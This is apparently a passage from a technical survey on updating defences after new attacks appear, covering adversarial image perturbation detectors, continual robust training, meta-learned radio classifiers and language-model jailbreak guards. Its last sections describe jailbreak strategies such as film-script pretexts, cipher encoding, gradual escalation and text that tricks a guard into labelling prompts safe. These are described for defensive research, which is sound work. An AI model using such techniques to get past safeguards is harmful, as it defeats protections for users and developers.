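Σ_i = Σ + β · V

Here m and V are random, and α and β control the size of the change. The method then samples noise from the changed distribution, keeps it only at edges in the prominent parts of each picture, and adds it to half of the batch. The detector learns to tell the two halves apart.

The method assumes that different attacks produce noise with similar distributions, so that random variations on one attack will cover the others. Wang, Li and colleagues support this with a theorem that counts two distributions as close if the distance between them is below some number ε. Because ε can be as large as necessary, the theorem doesn't show that the variations cover any particular new attack, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

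The detector did well on eight unfamiliar attacks, with an AUROC between 0.986 and 0.994. AUROC is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so it is a poor measure of false alarms when attacks are rare. When the attacker also targeted the detector, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.91.

The choice of starting attack made little difference. On CIFAR-10, AUROC stayed above 0.99 with every starting attack tested. This suggests that the random variation accounts for most of the performance and that fitting one attack closely adds little, at least when the attacks are similar. The restriction to edges mattered a great deal for some attacks. Without it, AUROC on one diffusion-based attack fell from 0.922 to 0.555, barely better than guessing.

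The detector became clearly worse with fewer than 500 noise images, and its AUROC fell as low as 0.828. A defender with ten attacked images has only one fiftieth of that number.

| Model | What it learns from | Amount used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| NAG | The classifier and clean images | 10,000 clean images, no attacked ones |
| Universal adversarial networks | The classifier and its training data | 40,000 to 50,000 clean images, no attacked ones |
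| Wong and Kolter's learned sets | Pairs of clean and altered images | About 59,000 to 600,000 pairs for digits and CIFAR-10 |
| Perturbation Forgery | Noise from a known attack | 1,000 noise images, with worse results below 500 |

### Ten examples in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose a defender has ten perturbations δ₁ to δ₁₀ of CIFAR-10 images, each a list of 3,072 numbers, and wants to fit a normal distribution to them. With δ̄ as their average, the sample covariance is

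S = (1/9) · Σ (δ_i − δ̄)(δ_i − δ̄)ᵀ

The ten differences δ_i − δ̄ add up to zero, so the other nine determine the tenth. S therefore has rank at most 9, meaning that it contains variation in at most nine independent directions and none in the remaining 3,063 or more.

A sample from this distribution is always a mixture of the ten observed perturbations. If the attacker's next perturbation points in an unrelated direction, these mixtures can reproduce on average only about 0.3% (10/3,072) of its squared length. The defender learns nothing about the other 99.7% by drawing more samples. Even the 1,000 noise images in Perturbation Forgery have no variation in at least 2,073 of the 3,072 independent directions of a CIFAR-10 image, though the random changes to the covariance can add some.

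Anything else has to come from prior knowledge. The simplest addition is a little variation in every direction:

S_λ = (1 − λ) · S + λ · s² · I

where I is the identity matrix, s² is a chosen variance, and λ sets the balance. This fills in the missing directions, but only with plain random noise. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a change in a random direction typically moves the score by about 1/55 as much as the worst change of the same length.

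A formula with few unknowns, such as the lamp's strength and direction, is far more useful. But the eight pictures show light from only one side, so the defender needs to know how lamps work to expect light from the other side.

The defender could also train a perturbation model in advance on many known changes. Wong and Kolter's lighting model, for example, represents how light falls across a scene. A defender could use it to encode each of the eight pairs from the door, then train on changes with similar values of z. The defender would then need the eight pairs only to locate the attack within a known family of changes, which is much easier than using them to describe the whole family. NAG gives some reason to think that a few numbers can be enough, since Mopuri and colleagues got similar results whether the generator took 10, 50 or 100 random inputs. But the generator still needed 10,000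 images for training, and a lighting model would not help against an attack that bends the picture.

For text, a large language model can provide the prior knowledge needed to generate more attack examples from a few, since it can already reword a request in many ways. Proliferation relies on this ability by having a language model write variants of an observed jailbreak.

### When the clean input is missing

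So far, we have assumed that the ten perturbations are known. In deployment, the defender receives x′ without x, so there are no pairs to learn from. A purifier can estimate x, but as the earlier example showed, the perturbation computed from that estimate may be almost entirely error even when the label is right. A perturbation model fitted to ten such estimates would mostly learn the purifier's errors.

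Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, studied how to recover the perturbation from the attacked image alone. They first trained a denoising network to make its output as close as possible to the clean image. The classifier gave the same answer for the denoised image as for the clean one in only 42.8% of tests. Even a small error in pixel values can leave the attack in place or create a new mistake.

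Their improved version adds two requirements to the training. The classifier must give the same output for the denoised image D(x′) as for x, and the same output for x + (x′ − D(x′)) as for x′. The second requirement tests whether the estimated perturbation still fools the classifier when added to the clean image. A perturbation model needs this property because samples that have lost the harmful part of the attack would not help train the classifier. Gong and colleagues found consistent improvements over plain denoising across several attacks.

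But the denoiser must learn from pairs of clean and attacked images, which the defender can make only with known attacks. It may carry over to a new attack that also makes small pixel changes, the type Gong and colleagues studied. There is less reason to expect it to recognize a gradual change in lighting.

Other researchers have estimated perturbations to identify the attack. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) trains a network to reconstruct the clean image, then uses the difference between the attacked image and the reconstruction to identify the attack algorithm. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) tries methods that need no knowledge of the attack, such as compressing the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracting the result from the original attacked image. The difference sometimes shows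 a visible mark.

Identifying an attack takes less precision than imitating it. If the estimate is good enough to match a known algorithm, the defender can run that algorithm on the training data instead of building a perturbation model. If it matches no known algorithm, the defender learns only that the attack is new.

Wong and Kolter partly removed the need for a clean original by training one model on pairs of corrupted versions of the same picture. The encoder's error rose from 0.005 to 0.019, but the error from directly searching the learned set for the best match rose only from 0.006 to 0.007. An attacker who submits many altered versions of one image might accidentally provide such pairs. At the office, though, two pictures of the man under the same lamp would show almost no difference in lighting, so the model would have little to learn from.

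### When the attacker turns to the updated model

The observed perturbations also depend on the model deployed at the time. Suppose a linear classifier gives an input with two features the score 3x₁ + x₂, and a positive score is correct. An attacker who can make a change of length 1 lowers the score most by adding (−0.95, −0.32), which reduces it by 3.16. The defender collects ten examples of this change and retrains the classifier until the change has no effect. The new score might be −x₁ + 3x₂, if the data allow it. But the attacker can then switch to (0.32, −0.95), which lowers the new score by 3.16, so the update doesn't help against an attacker who adapts to it.

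The networks from 2017 give a rough idea of how much a perturbation depends on the classifier it was trained against. Patterns that Hayes and Danezis trained against one CIFAR-10 classifier, ResNet-101, gave it an error rate of 85.1%, but the same patterns gave another, VGG-19, an error rate of 51.4%. An updated classifier usually resembles its predecessor more than these two resemble each other, so old perturbations would probably work better on it than the ResNet-101 patterns did on VGG-19, though they would still not be the most damaging ones available.

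Ordinary adversarial training avoids this problem by computing new attacks against the current weights at every step, but sampling from a fixed distribution does not. Wong and Kolter's approach also searches again at each step, but only among the changes in the learned set, so its success depends on whether that set is wide enough. Their training pairs covered a broad range of blur, weather and light, and nobody had selected them to fool a classifier. An attacker sends only the changes that work best against the current model, so ten examples may show only a small part of what the attacker can do.

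The lamp attack depends less on the target model than a computed pattern does. After an update, the attacker can change the light's strength and direction, but the attack still consists of light from a lamp. Perturbation models therefore seem more promising for physical attacks and other simple, repeatable changes than for patterns that an attacker recomputes for every image and every model.

### Thirty synthetic attacks

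Wang, Ling and colleagues came closest to testing generated attacks in a few-shot update. They used Perturbation Forgery to make a series of synthetic attacks and updated CAD on each in turn. They then measured CAD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four real attacks that it had not trained on (DIM, NIM, VNIM and VMIM).

| Synthetic attacks so far | Average accuracy on the four unseen attacks |
|---|---|
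| 0 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.802 |
| 20 | 0.861 |
| 30 | 0.887 |
| 40 | 0.888 |

Thirty synthetic attacks raised the average by almost 17 points, and another ten added almost nothing. In the earlier test with real attacks, four updates raised it by about five points. Each real attack therefore raised the average more, by about 1.3 points compared with 0.8 for each of the first ten synthetic attacks. But a defender can make synthetic attacks without waiting for an attacker.

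Wang, Ling and colleagues did not use any examples of the four test attacks to make the synthetic ones, so the experiment tests whether a variety of synthetic attacks prepares the model for unseen ones, not whether a defender can reconstruct a new attack from a few cases. The gain comes from preparation before an attack, which would help a model meet the looser tolerance δ_u when a new one appears.

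The gain is also limited to close relatives of PGD, an attack the defence model had already trained on. The four test attacks targeted the original classifier, so the results don't show how CAD would do against someone who computed new perturbations for the updated system. Wang, Ling and colleagues say that the defence levels off and may eventually need no further updates, but their evidence covers only this one family of attacks. Training on added noise does little to prepare a model for an attack such as StAdv, which moves pixels around.

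A brief search found no published work from 2025 or 2026 that fits a perturbation model to a few attacked inputs from an unknown attack and then updates a classifier with samples from that model, though it may have missed some. A proper test would give the defender ten attacked images without their clean originals, and would attack the classifier again after the update. The method would also have to beat training directly on the ten images and training on random variations of an attack the defender already knows, both of which take less work.

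## Fine-tuning when the attack's formula is known

Once the engineers know the formula for the lamp attack, they can generate as many labelled examples as they like from the training photographs, instead of relying on eight pictures from the door. They still have to preserve the model's existing defences when they fine-tune it.

Fine-tuning a model against a new attack can make it less robust to earlier ones. In one experiment by Dai and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had 54.50% accuracy under the StAdv attack after an update against it. Two later updates, each for a different attack, reduced its accuracy under StAdv to 3.93%.

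### Initial training and repeated updates

Dai and colleagues call their method regularized continual robust training. The defender first trains a network on one known attack for 100 passes over the training data. Each time a new attack appears, the defender fine-tunes the network for 10 more passes. Both stages minimize the usual loss on attacked images plus a penalty:

λ · average over x of [ max over x′ in T(x) of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ]

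Here f(x) is the list of logits (the raw scores the network gives each class) and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a clean cat photograph gets logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and an attack changes them to 3 and 2. The answer is still "cat", but the logits have moved by √2 (about 1.41). The penalty discourages this movement even though the attack has not yet caused a mistake.

Finding the largest movement exactly would take many steps, so Dai and colleagues approximate it with a single gradient step for each image. Computing the penalty requires the clean input and the formula but no label.

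### A bound on the gap between two attacks

The reason for the penalty is a theorem about one model under two attacks, A and B. Let d_A(x) be the furthest that attack A can move the logits of image x, and d_B(x) the same for attack B. If the model's expected loss is at least as high under A as under B, then with probability at least 1 − ρ,

Loss_A − Loss_B ≤ M₁ · (1/n) · Σ [ d_A(x_i) + d_B(x_i) ] + D

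D = M₂ · √( log(2/ρ) / (2n) )

The sum runs over n randomly drawn images. M₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss.

The proof has three steps:

1. On any one image, the two losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the logits of its two attacked versions.
2. That distance is no greater than the distance from one attacked version to the clean image plus the distance from the clean image to the other.
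3. The average over n images may differ from the average over all possible images, and D allows for this.

If M₁ is 1 and the two attacks move the logits by 0.2 and 0.3 on average, the gap is at most 0.5 + D. With M₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, D is about 0.04 for 1,000 images and 0.43 for 10. The bound for 10 images is therefore about 0.93, which barely limits the gap because the loss can't exceed 1. A defender who knows the attack's formula can make D small by running both attacks on thousands of images.

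The published D appears to be too small by a factor of two. The difference between two losses can lie anywhere from −M₂ to M₂, but the proof uses a range of only M₂. Correcting this gives about 0.09 for 1,000 images and 0.86 for 10.

The theorem doesn't require one attack space to contain the other, unlike the 2022 result on unforeseen attacks. But a small gap doesn't make a model robust. A network that gives every image the same logits has no gap and classifies about 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly. An unknown attack could also cause a large movement, as with the penalty proposed in 2022.

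The theorem's main limitation for studying forgetting is that it compares two attacks on one model. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't compare the models before and after an update. They did track the losses while fine-tuning an L2-trained network on StAdv. The loss under the worse of the two attacks rose without the penalty but fell with it. The loss on clean images also fell with the penalty.

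### What the network forgets

The main CIFAR-10 experiment starts with L2 attacks and then introduces three other types. StAdv shifts pixels, L∞ attacks change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and ReColor changes the colours. The simplest update trains only on the newest attack. Updating on StAdv this way reduced accuracy under L2 attacks from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages, that accuracy fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%.

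When L∞ attacks arrived next, accuracy under StAdv dropped from 54.50% to 11.17% without the penalty and from 61.50% to 47.33% with it. Without the penalty, accuracy under L2 attacks recovered to 70.53%, although the update included no L2 attacks. L2 and L∞ attacks both make small changes to pixel values, so training on one probably helps against the other.

The experiments suggest that much of the lost accuracy under the earlier attack is avoidable, though some loss may be unavoidable if a network can't resist both attacks at once. In a second sequence, which began with L∞ attacks, training only on StAdv reduced accuracy under L∞ attacks from 51.44% to 31.14%. Training on both attacks kept it at about 44%, with similar accuracy under StAdv.

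### Replaying earlier attacks

A defender who keeps the formulas of earlier attacks can rerun them during each update. CAD's stored averages serve the same purpose for a defender without the formulas, but the formulas let a defender compute new examples of those attacks against the current weights.

*Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) studies classifiers that learn new classes over time. It reports that attacked training images speed up forgetting, and that keeping too little data from earlier stages leads to obfuscated gradients, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

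With the formulas at hand, the defender has to decide which attack to use on each image. Running every known attack and training on the worst result is thorough but slow. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, proposed using one attack per batch of images and choosing it at random in proportion to its recent error rate:

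probability of attack p = err(p) / (sum of err over all the attacks used)

The defender gets these error rates from the training batches, so measuring them requires no extra attacks. Suppose a network misclassifies 30% of images under L2 attacks and 98% under StAdv. StAdv would then get about 77% of the batches at first, and its share would fall towards one half as the network learned to resist it.

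Croce and Hein developed this for L2 and L∞ attacks and for L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values. They trained only on L1 and L∞ attacks. For a linear classifier, the inputs it classifies correctly all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If both attack spaces lie on that side, every point between them does too. For CIFAR-10, with L1 changes limited to 12 and L∞ changes to 8/255, the combined region contains an L2 ball with a radius of a little over 0.6. This is larger than the usual L2 limit of 0.5, so L2 attacks need no separate training. The argument is exact only for linear classifiers, but its conclusion also held in experiments on deep networks.

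A small network trained on L∞ attacks withstood all three attack types on 7.7% of CIFAR-10 images. Three passes of fine-tuning raised this to 42.2% in about eight minutes. Training on the worst of the three attacks also reached 42.2% but took about 23 minutes. Starting from a network without adversarial training gave much poorer results, so the speed depends on having done that training first.

Replaying the attacks seems to matter more than weighting them by error rate. Choosing between L1 and L∞ with equal probability gave the same 42.2%, and results within 0.7 points for networks first trained on other attacks. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned a large L∞-trained network on L1 attacks alone, accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2% under L1 attacks but fell from 65.6% to 33.9% under L∞ attacks. Their replay method limited the drop under L∞ attacks to 11.3 points and reached 58.3% under L1 attacks.

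### Five ways to update

Dai and colleagues extended the sampling rule to other kinds of attack and compared it with the alternatives. The table shows accuracy under StAdv throughout the CIFAR-10 sequence. "All four" counts an image as correct only if the final network classifies it correctly under every attack. The hours are the total for the three updates.

| Update | StAdv, after StAdv update | StAdv, after L∞ update | StAdv, after ReColor update | All four | Hours |
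|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.50% | 11.17% | 3.93% | 2.49% | 7.5 |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 61.50% | 47.33% | 25.77% | 19.20% | 10.7 |
| Sampled by error rate | 54.27% | 48.07% | 44.81% | 29.44% | 7.0 |
| Sampled by error rate, with penalty | 65.14% | 61.55% | 58.50% | 34.92% | 9.7 |
| Worst known attack for each image | 58.67% | 56.68% | 57.53% | 36.02% | 18.1 |

The penalty slows forgetting but isn't a substitute for replay. With the penalty but no replay, accuracy under StAdv still fell by more than half over two updates. Replay by sampling took less total time than training only on the newest attack and preserved far more robustness. Adding the penalty to replay by sampling raised the final score by 5.48 points. Dai and colleagues describe this as a gain across three attacks (L2, StAdv and ReColor), but the 5.48-point figure matches the scores for all four.

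Sampling also saves more time as the list of attacks grows. An update on the worst known attack took 4.00 hours with two attacks and 8.45 hours with four, while sampling without the penalty took about 2.3 hours in both cases.

For the StAdv update, the penalty added 1.07 hours to sampling and 7.7 points to accuracy under the worse of the two known attacks. At the earlier rate of 80 successful attacks an hour, about 86 more attacks would succeed during the extra time. The accuracy gain could be worth that delay for a service that expects attacks to continue for weeks.

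The invented tolerances from earlier gave the defender a day to bring the error under old and new attacks together below 40%. The defender met the time limit but missed the error target, despite having the attack's formula and the labels. Sampling with the penalty took 3.47 hours to respond to StAdv, and the updated network still erred on 44.2% of images under the worse of the two attacks. Training for 25 passes instead of 10 didn't help, leaving the error at 45.0%.

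The paper reports two different times for initial training with the penalty. The main results give 17.2 hours, the figure used earlier, but a longer table gives 11.15 hours for the same accuracies, only about a third more than without the penalty. With either figure, initial training and three updates took less time than the 61 hours needed to train from scratch on the worst of the four attacks.

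### Results on other data and in another order

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also tried the attacks in a second order, L∞, StAdv, ReColor and then L2. The table gives the share of images on which the final network withstood all four attacks.

| Data and first attack | Sampled | Sampled, with penalty | Worst known attack | Trained from scratch on the worst attack |
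|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, L2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

The penalty clearly helps in two of the six cases and lowers the score in one. On CIFAR-10, starting with L∞ instead of L2 attacks improved plain sampling by 7.79 points, more than the penalty did in the original order. The attack a defender prepares for first can therefore matter more than the method used for later updates. Dai and colleagues leave open how to choose that first attack.

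Training on the worst known attack without a penalty beats sampling with a penalty in five of the six cases. A defender with enough computing power might do better to use it to run more attacks. The comparison doesn't include training on the worst attack with the penalty.

They also tested applying the penalty only during the update, using 144 pairs of initial and new attacks on ImageNette. It generally improved accuracy under the worse attack of each pair, by as much as 8.66 points, but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Replacing the penalty's attacks with random noise had helped in initial training, but in updates it often reduced robustness.

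### An update can weaken the defence against the next attack

Replay protects only against attacks already on the defender's list. Before any update, the CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty had 34.00% accuracy under L∞ attacks, which it had not yet trained on. The StAdv update, with sampling and the penalty, reduced this to 15.36%, a drop that a defender who tested only known attacks would have missed.

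This matters for the looser tolerance δ_u, set at 70% in the earlier example. The initial network barely met it, but after the StAdv update the error under the worst of the four attacks was about 85%. The update made the network more robust to StAdv but less robust to the L∞ attacks that came next. Accuracy under ReColor, which was also still unknown, fell only slightly, from 65.46% to 63.31%, so the effect varies between attacks.

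### Learning to adapt quickly

Another approach is to train a network beforehand so that a small update will have a large effect. Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah (2025) tested this on radio signals in *Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*. A transmitter can encode data in a radio wave in several ways, called modulation types, and the classifier identifies which one the transmitter used. The attacker broadcasts interference designed to make the classifier choose wrongly.

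The method is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model on many small learning tasks so that it learns new ones faster. Here each task is a set of signals altered by one attack. The training loop repeats these steps:

1. Pick an attack, and split its altered signals into a support set and a query set.
2. Copy the current weights θ and update the copy on the support set: θ′ = θ − α · ∇ℓ_support(θ). This step can be repeated.
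3. Measure the updated copy's loss on the query set.
4. Change the original weights θ to reduce that loss.

This loop optimizes the weights to work well after a small update, rather than immediately as in ordinary training. In the full version, called MAML, the last step has to account for how θ affects θ′, which takes extra computation. FOMAML and Reptile are simpler approximations of MAML. When a new attack appears after deployment, the defender runs only the second step, using whatever labelled examples are available.

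Bamdad and colleagues paired each of five attack methods with each of 11 substitute networks, which they used to compute the interference. This gave 55 tasks, 50 for training and 5 for testing. The signals came in 11 modulation types. The table shows how many labelled examples of the new attack each classifier needed to reach roughly the same accuracy. They chart the error rates but don't state that accuracy as a number.

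| Preparation | Examples per type | Update time | Initial training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 11.60 s | None |
| Clean signals | 60 | 2.25 s | 412 s |
| Adversarial training on one attack | 30 | 1.43 s | 418 s |
| Meta-learning (MAML) | 2 | 0.42 s | 899 s |

Two examples per type is 22 signals in total, compared with 330 for the classifier with ordinary adversarial training. The initial training requires formulas for the attacks it uses, but the update doesn't require the new attack's formula, so this kind of preparation could also help a defender who has only a few labelled cases.

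The attacks in the test were probably less new than they appear from the results. Each of the five methods appears in 11 tasks, one for each substitute network. Since only five tasks were held out, at least six tasks from every method remained in training. Every test task therefore used a method seen in training, though it could combine that method with a different network. The attacker also computed the interference on substitute networks, not on the updated classifier.

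The meta-learned classifiers also had more varied training, on 50 tasks, while the adversarially trained baseline was trained on one specific attack. Even with no examples of the new attack, the meta-learned classifiers did better than the pretrained baselines with ten examples per type. Much of their advantage was therefore present before any update, and it may come from the variety of attacks in training. Ordinary adversarial training on the same 50 tasks would show how much the meta-learning loop adds.

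## Blocking new jailbreaks of language models from a few examples

A guard in front of a language model has a simpler task than an image classifier under attack. The classifier has to find the right class, possibly out of a hundred, while the guard only decides whether to block a request. It can block a disguised request without recovering the attacker's original wording. But it can also fail by blocking harmless requests.

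The defender can also use a general language model, which can often identify the trick behind one jailbreak and apply it to other requests.

### A thousand examples from one

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built a defence on this ability. Attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, so they proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly. The defender observes a successful jailbreak, has a language model write many similar ones, and updates the defence with them. They call the second step proliferation, and it works as follows:

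1. The defender gives the language model one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request.
2. The model summarizes the strategy behind the jailbreak.
3. It writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to the new request.
4. The defender repeats this with other requests, for 1,000 attempts per strategy.

Suppose the observed jailbreak presents a question about identity theft as research for a film script. A guard trained only on this prompt could learn to block questions about identity theft. Proliferation generates prompts that use the same film-script pretext to ask about many other crimes, so the guard can't rely on the subject to recognize the attack. The guard could still learn to block everything about films, so the training data must also include ordinary prompts.

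Not every attempt works. In one failure that Peng and colleagues print, the target request was harmful, but the new prompt asks for a household device to warn neighbours of an emergency. They describe no step that removes such failures, so the guard probably trained on some harmless requests labelled as attacks.

### Five ways to use the examples

Peng and colleagues compared five defences on their benchmark, RapidResponseBench. They tested each defence against new prompts from the observed jailbreak strategies and against unseen variants of those strategies.

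| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes a text-matching pattern for each example, and any match blocks the prompt | Strong on observed strategies, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Fine-tuned guard | An existing guard trains on the attacks and on ordinary prompts | Best on both, with little increase in refusals |
| Embedding classifier | A small network turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier separates attacks from ordinary prompts | Lost much of its effect on unseen variants |
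| Examples in the guard's context | The guard sees the five stored attacks most similar to the incoming prompt | Lost less on unseen variants than the patterns or the embedding classifier |
| Defensive suffix | The system adds a reminder of the model's principles to the end of the prompt | Sometimes better on unseen variants than on observed strategies |

False alarms can build up across the regular expressions. The defender tries to write one for every example, which could mean about 6,000 patterns. If each pattern matched one in a million unrelated harmless prompts, independently of the rest, together they would block about 0.6% of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues checked each pattern against a fixed set of ordinary prompts, but a few thousand prompts would rarely reveal an error that uncommon.

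Fine-tuning changes the guard's weights by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is 8 and α is 32. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, but B and A together contain only 65,536. The guard trains on about 6,000 attacks and as many ordinary prompts, in a single pass of about 375 steps.

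A guard could reduce successful attacks by blocking more prompts of every kind. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after training so that the system refused the same share of prompts as before. They chose the threshold using the training data, and the new guard had already seen the ordinary prompts in that data, so its refusal rate on new prompts could still rise a little.

### Results on six strategies

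The attacks covered six strategies known in 2024. One uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt until it works, and another hides the request inside a different task, such as completing computer code. The other four ask the model to relax its rules, fill the prompt with examples of compliance, lead a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject, or write the request in a cipher. The unseen variants include changes such as added misspellings or a different cipher.

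The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each guarded by Llama-Guard-2-8B. Peng and colleagues ran every strategy on 100 harmful requests to make the training set and on another 100 to test the same strategies. They used a further 100 to test the variants.

After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the observed strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. These are relative reductions, so if 40% of attempts had succeeded before, as in the earlier invented example, 0.16% and about 2.6% would succeed afterwards. At 200 attempts an hour, that is about one success every three hours with the observed strategies and about five an hour with the variants. An attacker would therefore succeed much more often by altering a blocked strategy than by repeating it.

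The 99.6% reduction also depends on very few cases. Three models, six strategies and 100 requests make at most 1,800 attempts in a test set, so no more than about seven still succeeded. The reduction was clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

Proliferation accounts for much of the gain. Averaged over both test sets, 12% of attacks got past the fine-tuned guard without proliferation, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 attempts per strategy. For the version without proliferation, Peng and colleagues repeated the observed jailbreaks to make the training set equally large, so the gain came from the variety of the examples. Proliferation also roughly halved the success rates of attacks against the regular expressions and the embedding classifier. Without proliferation, the defensive suffix did better than the fine-tuned guard, but proliferation hardly improved it.

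The choice of model for proliferation mattered less. Attack success against the fine-tuned guard fell by about 40% from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion), but the decline was not steady. A defender with limited computing power might do better by generating more examples than by using a bigger model.

All five defences refused more ordinary prompts than the original system did, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The ordinary prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned guard's low refusal rate may partly reflect training on that collection. Automatic filters had also removed inappropriate content from WildChat, probably including many of the harmless but sensitive questions that a guard is most likely to block by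 mistake.

### Fixed attacks against an updated guard

The benchmark assumes that a later check can identify successful jailbreaks, although nothing can stop them while the model is answering. In practice, a jailbreak that the check misses never becomes an example, so no update begins.

A language model judged which attacks succeeded. If it missed the same share of successes before and after the update, the percentage reduction would stay the same. Mistakes in the starting examples could do more harm. When the defender has one example per strategy, one wrong label can lead to 1,000 unsuitable training prompts, a sixth of all the attacks the guard trains on.

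Peng and colleagues also designed the unseen variants themselves, before updating the guard. Neither the main text nor the appendices describe rerunning the attacks on the updated system. This matters most for the strategy that rewrites a prompt until it works. It could use each refusal from the original system to improve its next attempt, but a fixed test prompt gets only one attempt against the new guard. The 93.6% therefore measures protection against alterations chosen in advance, and the figure could be much lower for an attacker who responds to the update.

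In their appendices, Peng and colleagues describe one attack adapted to the original guard. The guard had blocked every attempt to fill the prompt with examples of compliance, so they added text that led it to classify the prompt as safe. Attackers can try to manipulate the guard directly because it is also a language model. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who know about rapid response may find new ways to exploit it.

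The guard also learned all six strategies in one update. A real defender would face them one at a time, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether learning the sixth would weaken protection against the first.

### Guards that learn in service

Since 2025, several groups have studied guards that keep learning after deployment. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) first tested an existing guard, LlamaGuard-8B, and reports that it caught 50% of jailbreaks built on a template, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those in an encoded format. *DARWIN* (2026) likewise criticizes newer guards for learning from fixed datasets and not changing afterward.

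The most detailed account of updates in a commercial service comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that has updated Sangfor's guard model since April 2026. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than most of the models it protects.

SESG starts from at least 30 examples of a new threat, which a security team has confirmed. For a new jailbreak, a language model turns the examples into rewriting rules, o₁ to o_k, and applies them to a plain request s:

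x = o_k( … o₂(o₁(s)) … )

Sangfor has already labelled the request s as harmful or harmless, and its disguised version x keeps that label. Peng and colleagues used ordinary conversations as their harmless examples, whereas SESG also puts harmless requests into the new disguise, so the guard has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones instead of blocking every prompt that uses the disguise. On role-play prompts, the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked fell from 66.87% to 1.71% after the update, while the share of harmful requests caught stayed near 97.5%.

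Each round produces about 4,000 examples, which SESG sorts by difficulty. It runs the current guard on each one eight times and counts the example as hard if the guard ever gets it wrong or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones, taking relatively more from the label that the guard handles better.

Suppose 1,200 harmful and 800 harmless examples are hard. SESG adds 300 easy harmful examples (25% of 1,200) and 400 easy harmless ones (50% of 800), for a total of 1,500 harmful and 1,200 harmless examples. On requests for help with gambling, selecting examples this way gave an F1 score of 98.61, compared with 97.32 for all 4,000 examples and 90.06 for the hard ones alone.

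The F1 score counts both missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 100 · 2c / (2c + m + b)

Here, c is the number of harmful prompts caught, m the number missed, and b the number of harmless prompts blocked. Ming and colleagues published the scores before and after each of six updates. The last column gives the score for AdaptiveGuard, which looks for prompts unlike its training data and fine-tunes on them.

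| New threat | Before its update | After its update | After all six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 | 93.59 |
| Misinformation about territory | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 | 18.80 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 | 70.05 |
| Help with gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 | 86.35 |
| Role-play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 94.49 |
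| Mathematical notation | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 | 92.52 |

The scores before each update show how much the guard learned from it, whereas the published results for CAD on ImageNet-100 don't show how much CAD learned. The guard also forgot very little, as no score later fell more than 1.5 points below its level just after the relevant update. SESG avoids forgetting by training a new guard at each update on all the examples it has kept. This takes about six hours on eight graphics cards, which is practical because the guard is small.

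AdaptiveGuard failed on the two kinds of misinformation because its detector never flagged the prompts, which looked like ordinary text. On the other four threats, Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard all of SESG's examples, including those its detector had missed, but it still scored lower than SESG.

SESG deploys a new guard only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the guard comes close but falls short, SESG trains it further, concentrating on its remaining mistakes. In the role-play update, this extra training raised the scores on all five known threats by 1.4 to 5.0 points. But the score on mathematical notation, which the guard had not yet trained on, fell from 73.19 to 68.67. Similarly, an update against StAdv weakened image classifiers against the next attack.

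A round takes 16 hours: 2 for people to confirm and describe the threat, 5 to generate examples, 3 to check them and 6 to train. The extra training stage adds 8 hours. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. These figures don't include the time before somebody notices the attack and collects 30 examples of it.

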